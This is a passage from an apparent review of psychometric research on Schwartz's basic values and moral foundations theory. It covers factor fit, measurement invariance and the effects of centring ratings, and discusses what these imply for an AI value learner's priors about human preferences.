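Since the circle is continuous, researchers can cut it more finely. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, cut it into nineteen. They split Universalism into three (concern for people, nature and tolerance) and five other values into two each:

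- Self-Direction into thought and action
- Power into dominance and resources
- Security into personal and societal
- Conformity into rules and interpersonal
- Benevolence into caring and dependability

Stimulation, Hedonism, Achievement and Tradition are not subdivided. Face, the wish to avoid humiliation, lies between Power and Security, and Humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

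Separating societal from personal security can matter a good deal. In an earlier study in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued societal security tended to think immigration had bad consequences, but valuing personal security didn't predict that view. A learner with a single Security weight would fail to distinguish people who value one from people who value the other. The same review of older data found no consistent position for health, which landed well away from the other Security items in 45% of 255 samples, so a learner probably needs health as a separate feature.

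Schwartz and colleagues tested the nineteen values on 6,059 people in ten countries with a new questionnaire of three items per value. Their factor model gave each value its own factor and added one common factor for the tendency to rate everything high or low. The model fell short of their threshold of 0.90 on one fit index, so they dropped nine of the 57 items and moved another. The index was then above the threshold among people who answered on a six-point scale (0.915) and just below it among those who used an eleven-point scale (0.892). Because they chose the changes using the same data, these figures slightly overstate the model's fit.

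The order round the circle mostly matched the theory. The one large exception was that Benevolence and Universalism had swapped places in all 15 samples. A learner that relied on the published order would wrongly place Benevolence closer to Tradition than to Self-Direction for these people.

### From correlations to a map

Ten values make 45 pairs, and it is hard to see a circle in a list of 45 correlations. Multidimensional scaling turns the list into a map on which highly correlated values lie close together. It goes like this:

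1. Compute the correlation across people for every pair of values.
2. Convert each correlation into a target distance, shorter for higher correlations. The usual version keeps only their order, so that the most highly correlated pair should be the closest, and so on.
3. Place ten points on a plane.
4. Compare the distances d between the points with the targets d̂. A common measure of misfit is Stress = √(Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd²), which is 0 when the map meets every target.
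5. Move the points slightly to reduce Stress, adjust the targets, and repeat until no small move helps.
6. Check whether the points come in the predicted order.

Suppose we map only the four groups, and neighbouring groups correlate at 0.4 while opposite groups correlate at 0.1. A square with sides of length 1 fits perfectly, because neighbours are 1 apart and opposites, which correlate less, are 1.41 apart. If every correlation were 0.4 higher, even opposite groups would correlate at 0.5, but the map would be the same square because the order of the correlations would be unchanged. Opposite groups on such a map are those with the lowest correlation, which may still be positive, so a learner couldn't infer from the map that people who care about Power care less than average about Universalism.

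The last step also involves judgement, because researchers who map single items draw the boundaries between values themselves, and those boundaries may be curved. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) reports that earlier work has also shown that the method is biased towards producing circles.

### Where the circle holds

Steinmetz and colleagues therefore tested the circle with a model that data can contradict. The model treats the correlation between two values as a smooth function of the angle between them. It estimates the angles and measures how far the observed correlations depart from the function. The researchers gathered 318 correlation matrices covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. Few articles printed the correlations, and only 60 of the 230 authors they contacted sent any data. The matrices differed too much to pool, so the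 researchers first sorted them into eight clusters with similar correlations.

The last column of the table is the estimated correlation between values at opposite points of the circle, with measurement error removed.

| Main contents of the cluster | People | Statistical fit | Match to theory | Opposite values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic students | 11,152 | Unknown | Good | −1.00 |
| Eastern Europe, mostly European Social Survey | 74,136 | Inadequate | Very bad | 0.11 |
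| Culturally mixed | 20,220 | Inadequate | Very bad | 0.32 |
| Students, mainly Latin European, Latin American and German-speaking | 18,615 | Acceptable | Very good | −0.11 |
| Europe, outside the European Social Survey | 19,399 | Inadequate | Good | −0.03 |
| German-speaking and Nordic, mostly European Social Survey | 86,337 | Acceptable | Good | −0.20 |
| Latin European and English-speaking | 17,077 | Very good | Good | 0.04 |
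| English-speaking and Latin American, mostly Schwartz Value Survey | 4,743 | Very good | Bad | 0.62 |

Three of the eight clusters pass on both counts, but those three contain nearly half of the respondents. However, grouping similar matrices makes each cluster more likely to fit some tidy pattern, and most clusters still contained quite varied matrices.

Even in the three clusters where the circle holds, opposite values correlate between −0.20 and 0.04 (last column), which is too weak for a value learner to predict much about one from the other.

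In the two clusters that clearly fail, the circle collapses into two groups, with openness and self-enhancement on one side and conservation and self-transcendence on the other. Strack and Dobewall found something similar when they reanalysed 98 samples from 33 countries in the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2008. They divided the variance in people's answers into acquiescence, which is the tendency to give the same kind of answer whatever the item, and two axes that cross the circle diagonally. One axis contrasts personal with social values (e.g. Stimulation with Conformity), and the other contrasts growth with protection (e.g. Universalism with Security).

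The personal–social axis was present everywhere and accounted for 10% to 29% of the variance. The growth–protection axis accounted for 2% to 22%, with the highest share in Austria. In nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, it accounted for less than 5%, and a single item contributes about 5% in a 21-item survey. The axis was weaker in less developed countries, with a correlation of 0.76 between the share of variance it explained and an index of development.

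How people fill in questionnaires may explain some of this. Samples with more acquiescence had less growth–protection variance (r = −0.71), and Strack and Dobewall acknowledge that unfamiliarity with such tests could contribute. The two analyses also share much of their data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations. Still, in these countries a learner with a circular prior could get the sign of the correlation between Universalism and Security wrong, because the two values are almost opposite on the circle but fall on the same side when there is only the personal–social axis. In Ines's case, getting the sign wrong did three times as much harm as a correct assumption did good.

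The circle seems to be more than a product of Schwartz's own items, because Borg and colleagues got similar and robust solutions when they applied Schwartz's methods to the sociologist's questionnaire. Part of the circle could still come from the meanings of the words, which any questionnaire in ordinary language would share.

### Comparing countries

A learner that pools ratings across countries needs the questionnaire to work the same way in each. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier tests of the 21-portrait version in the European Social Survey. Those tests could separate only seven values and established metric but not scalar invariance. Researchers can therefore compare across countries how the seven values vary together, but not their averages, though many use this survey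 to compare countries.

The questionnaire for the nineteen values does better. Across eight countries, mostly with convenience samples, the loadings were equal for nearly all the values. The strict test established scalar invariance for ten values but failed in every country for seven, including Achievement, Tradition and both kinds of Conformity.

Cieciuch and colleagues then tried a looser test on the same data. It lets loadings and intercepts differ between countries by small random amounts, with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), rather than requiring them to be identical. Sixteen values passed, and the other three passed when the researchers raised the variance to 0.02. They question whether these allowances are too liberal, and the answer depends on the size of the difference being compared. A shift of 0.1 or 0.2 wouldn't matter between countries a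 full point apart on a six-point scale, but it could produce most of a difference of 0.3. A cautious learner could use the same correlations across these countries and keep a wide margin of error around each country's average for Tradition or Achievement.

China is a harder test because most of the work on the theory comes from Europe. An earlier reanalysis found that five of the six Chinese samples in Steinmetz and colleagues' data fitted the circle rather poorly, though a later study of 10,652 students supported the circle. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the nineteen-value questionnaire to 9,590 people in 2023 and 2024. The four groups of values were in their expected positions, but some individual values were not. Personal and societal security lay close to Universalism. Benevolence–dependability lay between self-enhancement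 and conservation, opposite Benevolence–caring, which should have been its neighbour.

Wang and colleagues explain these shifts through Chinese culture, in which people see their own safety as tied to everyone's and being dependable as a condition of success. Those explanations are plausible but came after the result. The dependability items also have low internal consistency (their reliability was 0.55), and well over half of the respondents whose age and sex were known were between 11 and 17. If the shift in dependability is real, though, a learner that observes a Chinese user taking great care to keep promises should be slower to infer that the user is also devoted to caring for friends.

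The four groups were fully comparable between men and women. The loadings were equal across age groups but the intercepts were not, so the same problem with averages can arise within one country.

### The average ranking

A learner that knows nothing about a person has to start from some average. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) found that the average ranking of values is surprisingly similar across the world. They surveyed representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, schoolteachers from 56 and students from 54. Benevolence came first in all three sets, followed by Self-Direction and Universalism. Power came last, with Tradition and Stimulation just above it. In 83% of the samples, the average ratings correlated at 0.80 or more with the worldwide pattern.

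A learner can't derive the ranking from the circle, or vice versa. Self-Direction is next to Stimulation on the circle, and Benevolence is next to Tradition, but the first value in each pair ranks near the top and the second near the bottom. The circle describes how people differ from the average. Someone who cares more than most about Self-Direction also tends to care more than most about Stimulation, while still rating Stimulation lower than Self-Direction.

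One exception to the ranking is the study by Wang and colleagues, whose respondents put societal security first, although they put Power last like everyone else. Agreement between national averages is also weak evidence about individuals, because averaging removes the differences between them. If a country were split between people who put Security first and people who put it last, its average would fall somewhere in the middle and be a poor guess for anyone living there.

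A learner can predict someone's values slightly better from personal details than by guessing the average. Among some 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey in 20 countries, Schwartz reports that age correlated at −0.37 with Stimulation and at 0.33 with Tradition. Correlations with sex were weaker, with none above 0.18. Age would explain about 14% of the variance in Stimulation, more than the correlation between opposite values would explain in any of the three clusters where the circle held.

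### What centring does to the correlations

Those clusters showed almost no negative correlation between opposite values, yet many studies of basic values report plenty. Much of the difference comes from centring, or subtracting each person's average rating from all their ratings, which leaves only how important each value is relative to that person's other values.

Suppose that ten values are evenly spaced round the circle, and that each rating has a variance of 1 made up of three parts. The first is shared: it raises or lowers all ten of a person's ratings equally, and has a variance of 0.3. The second is circular, so that it is highest at one point of the circle and lowest at the opposite point, and also has a variance of 0.3. The third is unique to each value and has a variance of 0.4. The correlation between two values at an angle θ is then

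r = 0.3 + 0.3 cos θ

For opposite values, cos θ is −1, so the circle's negative contribution to the correlation exactly cancels the shared part's positive contribution, and the correlation is 0.

Centring removes the shared part completely, since every rating contains the same amount of it. The circular part is untouched, because it averages to zero round a full circle. The unique part changes slightly. Its variance falls by a tenth, to 0.36, and any two values pick up a covariance of −0.04, because a high rating on one value raises the average that the researcher subtracts from the others. The correlation becomes

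r = (0.3 cos θ − 0.04) / (0.3 + 0.36)

which is −0.34 / 0.66, or about −0.52, for opposite values. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a statistical model could remove the shared part alone, without this side effect.

| Steps apart on the circle | Raw ratings | Centred ratings | Only the shared part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
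| 3 | 0.21 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −0.43 | −0.35 |
| 5 (opposites) | 0.00 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

The people and their answers are the same in every column. Centring itself produces some of the negative correlation in centred ratings. If there were no circle, only a shared part of 0.3 and a unique part of 0.7, every pair would correlate at 0.3 before centring and at −0.11 after it. Weak negative correlations in centred ratings are therefore not necessarily evidence of conflict between values.

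Real ratings look a lot like this example. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) analysed six samples. The largest, from the European Social Survey, had 54,673 people in 29 countries. The correlations between the ten values in that sample averaged 0.27, the same as in the example, and the lowest was −0.04, compared with 0 in the example. Across the six samples, between 76% and 100% of the raw correlations were positive.

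Borg and Bardi also computed the first principal component, the weighted sum of the ten ratings that captures as much of the variance as possible. It captured 34% of the variance in the European sample, as it would in the example, and its correlation with people's average rating was at least 0.978 in every sample. Centring therefore removes the largest dimension in the data.

Centring the ratings makes the values fit a circle more closely. When Borg and Bardi forced the values onto a perfect circle, Stress (a measure of misfit) in the European sample was 0.101 with raw ratings and 0.045 with centred ones. But without that constraint, the raw ratings fitted slightly better in all six samples.

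Centring may also explain the strange −1.00 for Nordic students in the results of Steinmetz and colleagues. In that cluster, 27 of the 45 correlations were negative, close to the 25 that centring makes negative in the example, so I suspect that some of those studies had centred their ratings.

### Putting people on the map

Multidimensional scaling discards the individuals once it has the correlations. Unfolding keeps them, by giving every person a point in the same space as the values. The researcher subtracts each rating from the top of the scale to get a dissimilarity δ, so that a rating of 6 out of 6 becomes 0 and a rating of 2 becomes 4. A program then looks for positions at which the distance d between each person and each value matches the dissimilarity, by minimising

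Σ (δ − b × d)²

over all people and all values, where b only sets the overall scale. Nothing in the method assumes a circle. If the value points form one, they do so because people who rate one value highly really do tend to rate its neighbours highly and the far side lower. This is much closer to Schwartz's argument about the individual than a correlation across people is.

An earlier analysis of five of the six samples used centred ratings. In all five, the values formed a circle on a flat map, with people scattered inside it. The samples came from Britain, the United States and Iran, ranged from 69 students to 2,261 British residents, and covered both questionnaires. The analysis used people's ratings from a single occasion, and only repeated measurement could show that someone who comes to care more about Power will then care less about Universalism.

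Borg and Bardi needed a third dimension to map raw ratings. Suppose Ines rates Benevolence 6, Stimulation 4 and Power 2, and a colleague rates them 5, 3 and 1. Centring makes their ratings identical. Without centring, the colleague has to be further than Ines from all three values. On a flat map, moving someone away from the values on one side brings them closer to those on the other, so the program moved people off the map instead. The values still lay on an almost flat circle. The lower people's average rating, the further they tended to be from the circle's plane, with correlations between −0.76 and −0.87.

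### Style or substance

How to treat this third dimension depends on what the average rating reflects. Schwartz has generally treated it as response style, a habit of using the high or low end of a scale regardless of the item. One argument for this is that when people with little formal education answered personality questionnaires, subtracting the average revealed the standard five personality factors very clearly, while the raw ratings did not show them. Acquiescence was also stronger in the less developed countries that Strack and Dobewall studied, where more people may be unused to such questions.

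Borg and Bardi think a person's average rating may also reflect something real. People who rate all ten values high may be more "value-guided" than people who rate them all low. If so, the average should correlate with a sense of purpose, as it did in the European sample. The correlation was 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself, but only 0.11 with being religious and 0.09 with meeting friends often. Centring roughly halved the correlation between Self-Direction and a sense of direction, from 0.23 to 0.11, so it may remove meaningful information.

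This evidence doesn't settle the question, because people rate their purpose and self-esteem on scales too. A liking for the high end would raise those scores along with the value ratings and produce the same correlations. Schwartz and Bardi point to studies in Finland and Israel in which people who like to present themselves well did not rate values as more important. That counts against one kind of response style, but it doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing with everything. Even if the correlation of 0.24 were entirely genuine, it would account for only 6% of the variance in the average rating. It seems likely that the average rating reflects both response style and real differences in how important people find values, in unknown proportions.

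### Which correlation belongs in a prior

For many decisions, a learner doesn't need to know whether a high average rating reflects response style or substance. Suppose Ines is choosing between two jobs that are alike except that one would give her more Power and the other would do more for Universalism. If equal amounts are at stake, the difference in utility depends only on w(Universalism) − w(Power), which stays the same when the same amount is added to both weights. For such decisions, the learner should use the centred correlation, −0.52 in the example, and apply it to centred weights.

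The absolute size of Ines's weight on Universalism does matter when that value competes with something outside the list, such as the sleep she would lose by volunteering. If the average rating reflects real commitment, the learner should use the raw correlation. That is 0 in the example, so discovering that Ines cares a lot about Power should not change its guess about Universalism. If the average reflects only response style, the learner should remove the shared part and use −0.43. The centred correlation of −0.52 would be slightly too strong, because centring itself makes the correlation more negative. If a learner assumed −0.52 when the true correlation was 0, its error before seeing any direct evidence would be 27% larger than if it had ignored Power.

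Measurement error widens the gap between the style and substance readings. In the 15 samples of Schwartz and colleagues, the ten original values had average reliabilities between 0.66 and 0.83. At a reliability of 0.7, error would make up 0.3 of the 0.4 that is unique to each value in the example, leaving 0.1 of genuine variation. The correlation between the underlying values would then be −0.3 / 0.4, or −0.75, on the style reading and still 0 on the substance reading. Depending on the reading, the same ratings could remove more than half of a learner's uncertainty about Universalism or none of it.

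A learner could keep the three parts separate in its prior instead of choosing a single correlation: a general level for each person, a position on the circle, and a deviation for each value. The prior on the general level would stay wide until choices narrowed it. Researchers could ask the same people for ratings and for choices that require giving up something outside the list, such as sleep, money or comfort. If those who rate everything highly also give up more for their values, the average rating is meaningful and the learner should keep it. This approach assumes that ratings are related to what people do, which a questionnaire alone can't establish.

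## Surveys of moral foundations

Schwartz's questionnaires measure what matters to people in life. A value learner also has to model what people consider wrong, because moral objections lead them to turn down options they would otherwise like. Psychologists have mostly studied moral concerns with moral foundations theory, whose questionnaires appear in hundreds of studies. The results are a good reason to include several kinds of moral concern among a learner's features, but they are much less helpful for working out how people trade those concerns off against each other.

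### Five foundations

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) sets out its four assumptions: people are born with a first draft of morality, their culture revises it, their moral judgements start as quick intuitions and the reasoning comes afterwards, and morality has several separate sources. In their chapter *Moral Foundations Theory*, the theory's founders defend the last assumption, pluralism, against "monists" who build morality on a single concern, and they credit pluralism with discoveries that monists had missed.

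The original five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Purity is about avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination. Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), give an example from India, where Brahmins considered it immoral for a son to cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

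Researchers usually sort the five foundations into two groups. Landy and Bartels (2018) explain that both groups are supposed to restrain selfishness so that people can live together. Care and fairness, the individualizing foundations, do so by making people respect each other's rights and welfare. Loyalty, authority and purity, the binding foundations, limit people's freedom and give them roles in a group. American liberals tend to score slightly higher than conservatives on the individualizing foundations, and conservatives score higher on the binding ones. This pattern has replicated several times, but Zakharin and Bates note in *Remapping the foundations of morality* (2021) that a meta-analysis found almost no link between foundations and politics in Black samples.

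The founders never insisted on exactly five. They require a foundation to be common in people's judgements of others, to trigger automatic feelings, to be widespread across cultures, to show signs of being innate, and to fit an existing evolutionary explanation. A survey can't test all of this. If people who disapprove of unchastity also disapprove of foul language, their answers will form a factor whether they were born with the concern or learned both rules in the same church. Factor analysis therefore bears on how many kinds of concern there are, and hardly at all on innateness. (Researchers also disagree about whether people's scores are stable or heritable.)

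### Two questionnaires

The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, from 2011, has 30 items. Half ask how relevant a consideration is when the respondent decides whether something is right or wrong, and the other half are statements to agree or disagree with. The developers meant the statements to be more specific than the relevance items, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* objects that they are rather general too.

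Atari and colleagues replaced the whole questionnaire. They wrote 116 new items and cut them to 36 over several rounds of testing, which included samples from India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They dropped the relevance format because it had lowered the scales' consistency and confused some researchers. Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. The new version also splits fairness into equality and proportionality (reward in line with contribution), because critics had pointed out that people can care about one without the other.

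| Foundation | Item from the first questionnaire | Item from the 2023 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" | "We should all care for people who are in emotional pain." |
| Equality | "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others" (under fairness) | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." |
| Proportionality | No separate scale | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." |
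| Loyalty | "I am proud of my country's history" | "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country." |
| Authority | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." |
| Purity | "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed" | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." |

The names of the new scales are broader than their contents. Atari and colleagues define equality as equal treatment and equal outcomes, but all six equality items are about sharing money, resources or rewards. Someone who cares that courts treat rich and poor alike, but doesn't mind unequal incomes, would get a low score. Similarly, the purity scale's items on chastity and virginity load on the purity factor at 0.84 and 0.79, but its items on natural medicine and on treating the body as a temple load at only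 0.25 and 0.21. A high purity score would therefore give a learner little evidence that someone worries about contaminated food.

### How well five factors fit

The founders tested the first questionnaire on 34,476 people, mostly from Western countries, who answered online. Five correlated factors fitted better than any of the alternatives they tried, including one factor, or two for the individualizing and binding groups. Whether five fitted well is another matter, and it depends on which of two common indices one prefers:

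RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ₀² − df₀)

Here χ² measures the mismatch between the model and the data, N is the number of people, and df is the number of observed quantities minus the number of adjustable parameters in the model. The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which all the items are uncorrelated. RMSEA measures the misfit per degree of freedom, and CFI is the share of the baseline's misfit that the model removes. By convention, RMSEA should be below 0.06 and CFI above 0.95.

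Zakharin and Bates report that the five-factor model had an acceptable RMSEA of 0.046 but a CFI of 0.824, which is clearly too low. Both can happen at once if the items correlate weakly. The two figures together imply that even the baseline model had an RMSEA of only about 0.10, so there was little misfit to remove. A model would have needed an RMSEA of about 0.025 to reach a CFI of 0.95 on these data. The low CFI shows that the five factors miss a good part of the pattern in the answers, although that pattern was already weak.

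### One questionnaire, two verdicts

Two large international studies then reached opposite conclusions. In one, 8,055 students in 27 countries answered a 20-item version of the questionnaire. In each of the first nine countries, the five-factor model produced at least one correlation between foundations above 1, which is impossible and usually means the model has more factors than the data can separate. When the researchers regrouped the items based on the data, only half were grouped under their intended foundation. The regrouped model ran in six of the next nine countries but only two of the last nine.

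By contrast, Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, concluded from data on 30 societies that the five factors hold in both Western and non-Western cultures. The comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.94 in each group, though the factor loadings differed between the groups.

Part of the explanation is that the two studies analysed different items. Zakharin and Bates point out that Doğruyol and colleagues had only the 15 relevance items, while the 27-country study mixed both formats. Two items in the same format can correlate just because of how people respond to that format, and a model without a factor for format attributes that correlation to the foundations. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) found that, in data from 464,229 people, the fit improved greatly once the model allowed for the two formats.

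The short scales are also unreliable. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave the 20-item version to 1,496 students in Ghent, and the five-factor model would not converge because fairness and purity were too highly correlated. The reliabilities of these two scales were 0.41 and 0.50. At those reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.46 would imply a true correlation of 0.46 / √(0.41 × 0.50), or about 1.02, which exceeds the maximum of 1, so even modest observed correlations are enough to stop the model from converging.

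Doğruyol and colleagues pooled 30 societies into two blocks, of 4,971 and 1,997 people. Pooling gives stable estimates but can hide a country where the model fails. The other team tested countries one at a time, with between 139 and 411 students in each, so some of the model's failures there may be due to small samples.

The two verdicts also bear on different questions. A theory of five universal concerns may need only configural invariance, meaning that the same items group together everywhere. A learner that carries correlations from one country to another also needs equal loadings, and even the favourable study's results on loadings are discouraging.

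### From five to seven

Zakharin and Bates tried to build a model that would meet any standard of fit. They developed it on half of a British sample of 2,039 people and kept the other half to check it. The table shows how the CFI rose with each addition to the model.

| Model | Parameters | CFI, development half | CFI, held-back half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five foundations and two question formats | 130 | 0.843 | 0.828 |
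| Plus individualizing and binding factors | 161 | 0.901 | 0.883 |
| Plus two more foundations | 172 | 0.918 | 0.901 |
| Plus a left–right factor | 202 | 0.950 | 0.936 |
| Plus a general factor | 232 | 0.963 | 0.956 |

The two additional foundations come from splitting loyalty into loyalty to country and loyalty to clan, and separating sanctity (such as acting in a way God would approve of) from purity (such as avoiding disgusting things). The final model also fit well in three further samples, two of them American, but less well among 452 Chinese students (CFI = 0.932).

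This is decent evidence that five foundations are not enough to describe the answers, but weaker evidence for exactly seven. The split added only 0.018 to the CFI in the held-back half, though it used just 11 parameters. Most of the improvement came from factors that run across the foundations. The final general factor, which raises the answers to all items together, could be moral commitment or a habit of agreeing. A learner faces the same ambiguity with people's average ratings of basic values.

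The left–right factor is more useful because it shows an opposition between values. Items about fairness loaded on it at about 0.3, while items about respect for authority, sex roles and national pride loaded at about −0.5. Once the model had accounted for everything else, British respondents who scored high on one group of items tended to score low on the other. But people's politics may shape their answers, rather than the reverse. Zakharin and Bates describe an experiment in which adding partisan cues to the items changed how strongly people endorsed them.

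### Six foundations in nineteen nations

Atari and colleagues tested the new questionnaire on 3,902 people in 19 nations, about 205 in each. The samples matched national populations in age and gender better than the volunteers on the theory's website had. The six scales were mostly reliable, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.95.

The comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.979 in a model that allowed every item to load on all six factors. When each item could load only on its own foundation, the CFI fell to 0.896. The looser model is reasonable, because a statement about obeying one's parents may well involve both authority and loyalty. But the 0.979 on its own makes the six foundations look more separate than they are. For example, the item about loyalty in sports teams loaded at 0.36 on authority and only 0.10 on loyalty.

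The loadings hardly varied between nations. The intercepts varied more, and the researchers' standard allowed at most 25% of them to differ. Loyalty only just passed with 24.6%, but purity failed with 39.5%, so a learner shouldn't use this questionnaire to set different starting points for purity in Japan and Argentina. This weakness is common. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 233 publications and found no instrument with full scalar invariance across cultures.

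Even with equal loadings, the correlation between two foundations can differ between nations. Equality and proportionality correlated at 0.21 on average, which supports treating them as separate concerns, but the correlation ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Samples of 205 would produce some of that spread by chance, but after allowing for this, the true correlations still have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so most probably lie between 0 and 0.4.

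### Tests by other researchers

Other teams have mostly confirmed the six factors. Frisari, Bonora and colleagues (2025) did so with 947 Italian adults in *Italian adaptation and psychometric analysis of the moral foundations questionnaire 2*, but they established only configural invariance between men and women, which doesn't justify comparing the two groups' averages. Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández (2026), in *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2*, report good results from four preregistered studies in Spain. In Turkey, the six factors fitted the answers of 1,099 people very well, with a CFI of 0.990 in the looser kind of model.

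The division into individualizing and binding foundations was less well supported. In the Turkish data, the two groups correlated so highly that some versions of the model again produced correlations above 1, and the researchers chose a model with one general factor above the six foundations.

Wild and colleagues found much the same among 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana. A six-factor model had a CFI of 0.980, but the individualizing and binding groups correlated at 0.97. A one-factor model had a CFI of 0.956, which would also have passed the usual threshold. In the two-group model, every foundation except equality loaded above 0.90 on its group, which implies correlations of about 0.8 or higher among the other five. Care, loyalty and authority may really go together in a communal culture, as Wild and colleagues suggest, or some trainees may have rated everything highly. The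 average was above 4 out of 5 on four of the six scales, and purity had a reliability of only 0.58.

For Germany, only a plan exists so far. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) published the methods for *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* in March 2026, before collecting any data. They plan to recruit about 1,200 people and will count a CFI above 0.95 as good fit. They will also test whether loyalty splits into loyalty to country and loyalty to group, and warn that purity and loyalty may matter less to people in a secular country.

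### Putting a price on a foundation

De Buck and Pauwels also used the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, which, unlike the other questionnaires, measures what people would give up. Respondents state how much they would have to be paid to do something wrong, such as kicking a dog hard in the head. The options run from nothing to a million euros, mostly in tenfold steps, with a final option of "never for any amount of money". The answers are much closer to a rate of substitution, although the money is imaginary. The final option also lets people express absolute refusals, which a weighted sum can't represent.

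Ratings and prices agreed only moderately. With measurement error removed, the correlations between matching scales were 0.40 for care and fairness together, 0.32 for loyalty and authority, and 0.50 for purity. Even a learner given people's true ratings could therefore explain only 10% to 25% of the variation in their prices. Some disagreement is expected, because prices also depend on how badly people need money.

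The amounts of money people said they would require to commit different kinds of wrongdoing correlated between 0.71 and 0.84. If these hypothetical answers are a fair guide to behavior, a learner that sees someone refuse a bribe to betray their group should expect them to refuse money for cruelty too. This correlation would help the learner more than the differences between foundations would.

### Cooperation or harm

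Some critics think moral foundations theory lists the wrong foundations. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues argue that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. They count seven: helping family, loyalty to the group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness in dividing things, and respect for property. People can settle a conflict by standing up to an opponent (heroism) or giving way (deference). On this account, purity isn't a separate part of morality because it solves no problem of cooperation, and duties to family and group already include care. Curry and colleagues also argue that moral foundations theory merges concerns that should be separate and leaves out heroism.

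Defenders of the theory can reply that it was always open to additions, and Atari and colleagues did accept that earlier critics were right about equality. But if the list can always grow, nobody can refute it by finding something missing. The founders' five criteria are supposed to limit additions, but they leave room for disagreement. Defenders have a better case on purity. People with high purity scores attend religious services more often and disapprove more of casual sex, and none of Curry's seven categories seems to capture this.

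In the Turkish sample, the two questionnaires fit the data about equally well (the cooperation questionnaire had a CFI of 0.997), so statistical fit is not a reason to prefer either list. The six foundations explained more of the variation in measures such as religiosity and political views (12% on average, against 5%), while the cooperation questionnaire better predicted what people did with real money.

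Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein offer a simpler alternative. In their theory of dyadic morality, people judge how immoral an act is by how closely it resembles one template, in which an agent intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. Gray and Schein argue that people condemn impurity because they see harm in it, perhaps to the soul, to children or to society, and that cultures differ over morality because they see different acts as harmful.

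Haidt's main evidence against the harm template is that people condemn some taboo acts even when a story specifies that nobody was hurt, and then struggle to say why. They may invent any victims they mention to justify a reaction they already had. Gray and Schein answer that participants may not believe the act was harmless. Both readings fit the behaviour, so the dispute is partly about what counts as harm. If damage to the soul counts, the template covers nearly everything but no longer predicts who will object to what.

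*Representations of moral violations* tries to reconcile moral foundations theory with a rival, social domain theory, by suggesting that people may largely agree about the features of moral violations while disagreeing about which acts are violations. A learner mainly needs to predict which acts each person considers violations. Knowing that a person is generally concerned about harm isn't enough for this unless the learner also knows which acts that person considers harmful.

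### What a learner could take from the foundations

Surveys of moral foundations are most useful to value learning as a checklist of moral concerns that a learner may need to represent. Suppose a Brahmin man whose father has just died refuses a haircut before an important job interview. A learner whose only moral feature is physical or financial harm to others would treat the haircut as morally neutral and infer that he doesn't care much about the job. With a feature for purity or mourning customs, it could account for the refusal without lowering its estimate of his ambition. Followers of Gray and Schein could classify the same feature as perceived harm without changing the prediction.

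Some of Schwartz's values already resemble the moral foundations. Tradition and Conformity are close to authority, and Benevolence and Universalism are close to care. The foundations mainly add purity and proportionality. A designer should define features more specifically than the foundations do, separating equal treatment from equal incomes, country from family, and chastity from contamination. Curry's list would add courage and property.

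The theory is much less informative about tradeoffs, because it has no equivalent of Schwartz's circle and specifies no opposing pairs. If Ines has to divide a €1,000 bonus between two colleagues, one of whom did 70% of the work, equality favours €500 each, and proportionality favours €700 and €300. The two foundations conflict here, yet people who rate one highly tend to rate the other slightly higher too.

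If weights followed ratings and Ines's weight on equality were one standard deviation above average, a learner should expect her weight on proportionality to be 0.21 standard deviations above average. The expected gap between the two weights, which determines how she divides the money, would be 0.79. If the two concerns were opposites, with a correlation of −0.5, the gap would be 1.5. It would be 1.04 with the Belgian correlation and 0.53 with the Emirati one, so knowing her weight on equality would shift the learner's prediction of her split about twice as much in Belgium as in the Emirates. The learner would do better to ask Ines how she would split the bonus.

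## Choice experiments that look for a few dimensions of preference

Experimental economists ask people questions much like the one about Ines's bonus, then pay them according to their answers. Splitting a sum with a stranger costs participants money, unlike rating equality 5 out of 5, so these experiments come closer than questionnaires to the choices a value learner has to interpret. If a few dimensions explained hundreds of such choices, a learner could estimate a person's position on those dimensions and predict their other choices. Researchers have found such dimensions, but a person's position on them can depend heavily on how the researcher asks the questions.

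### How a choice becomes a measurement

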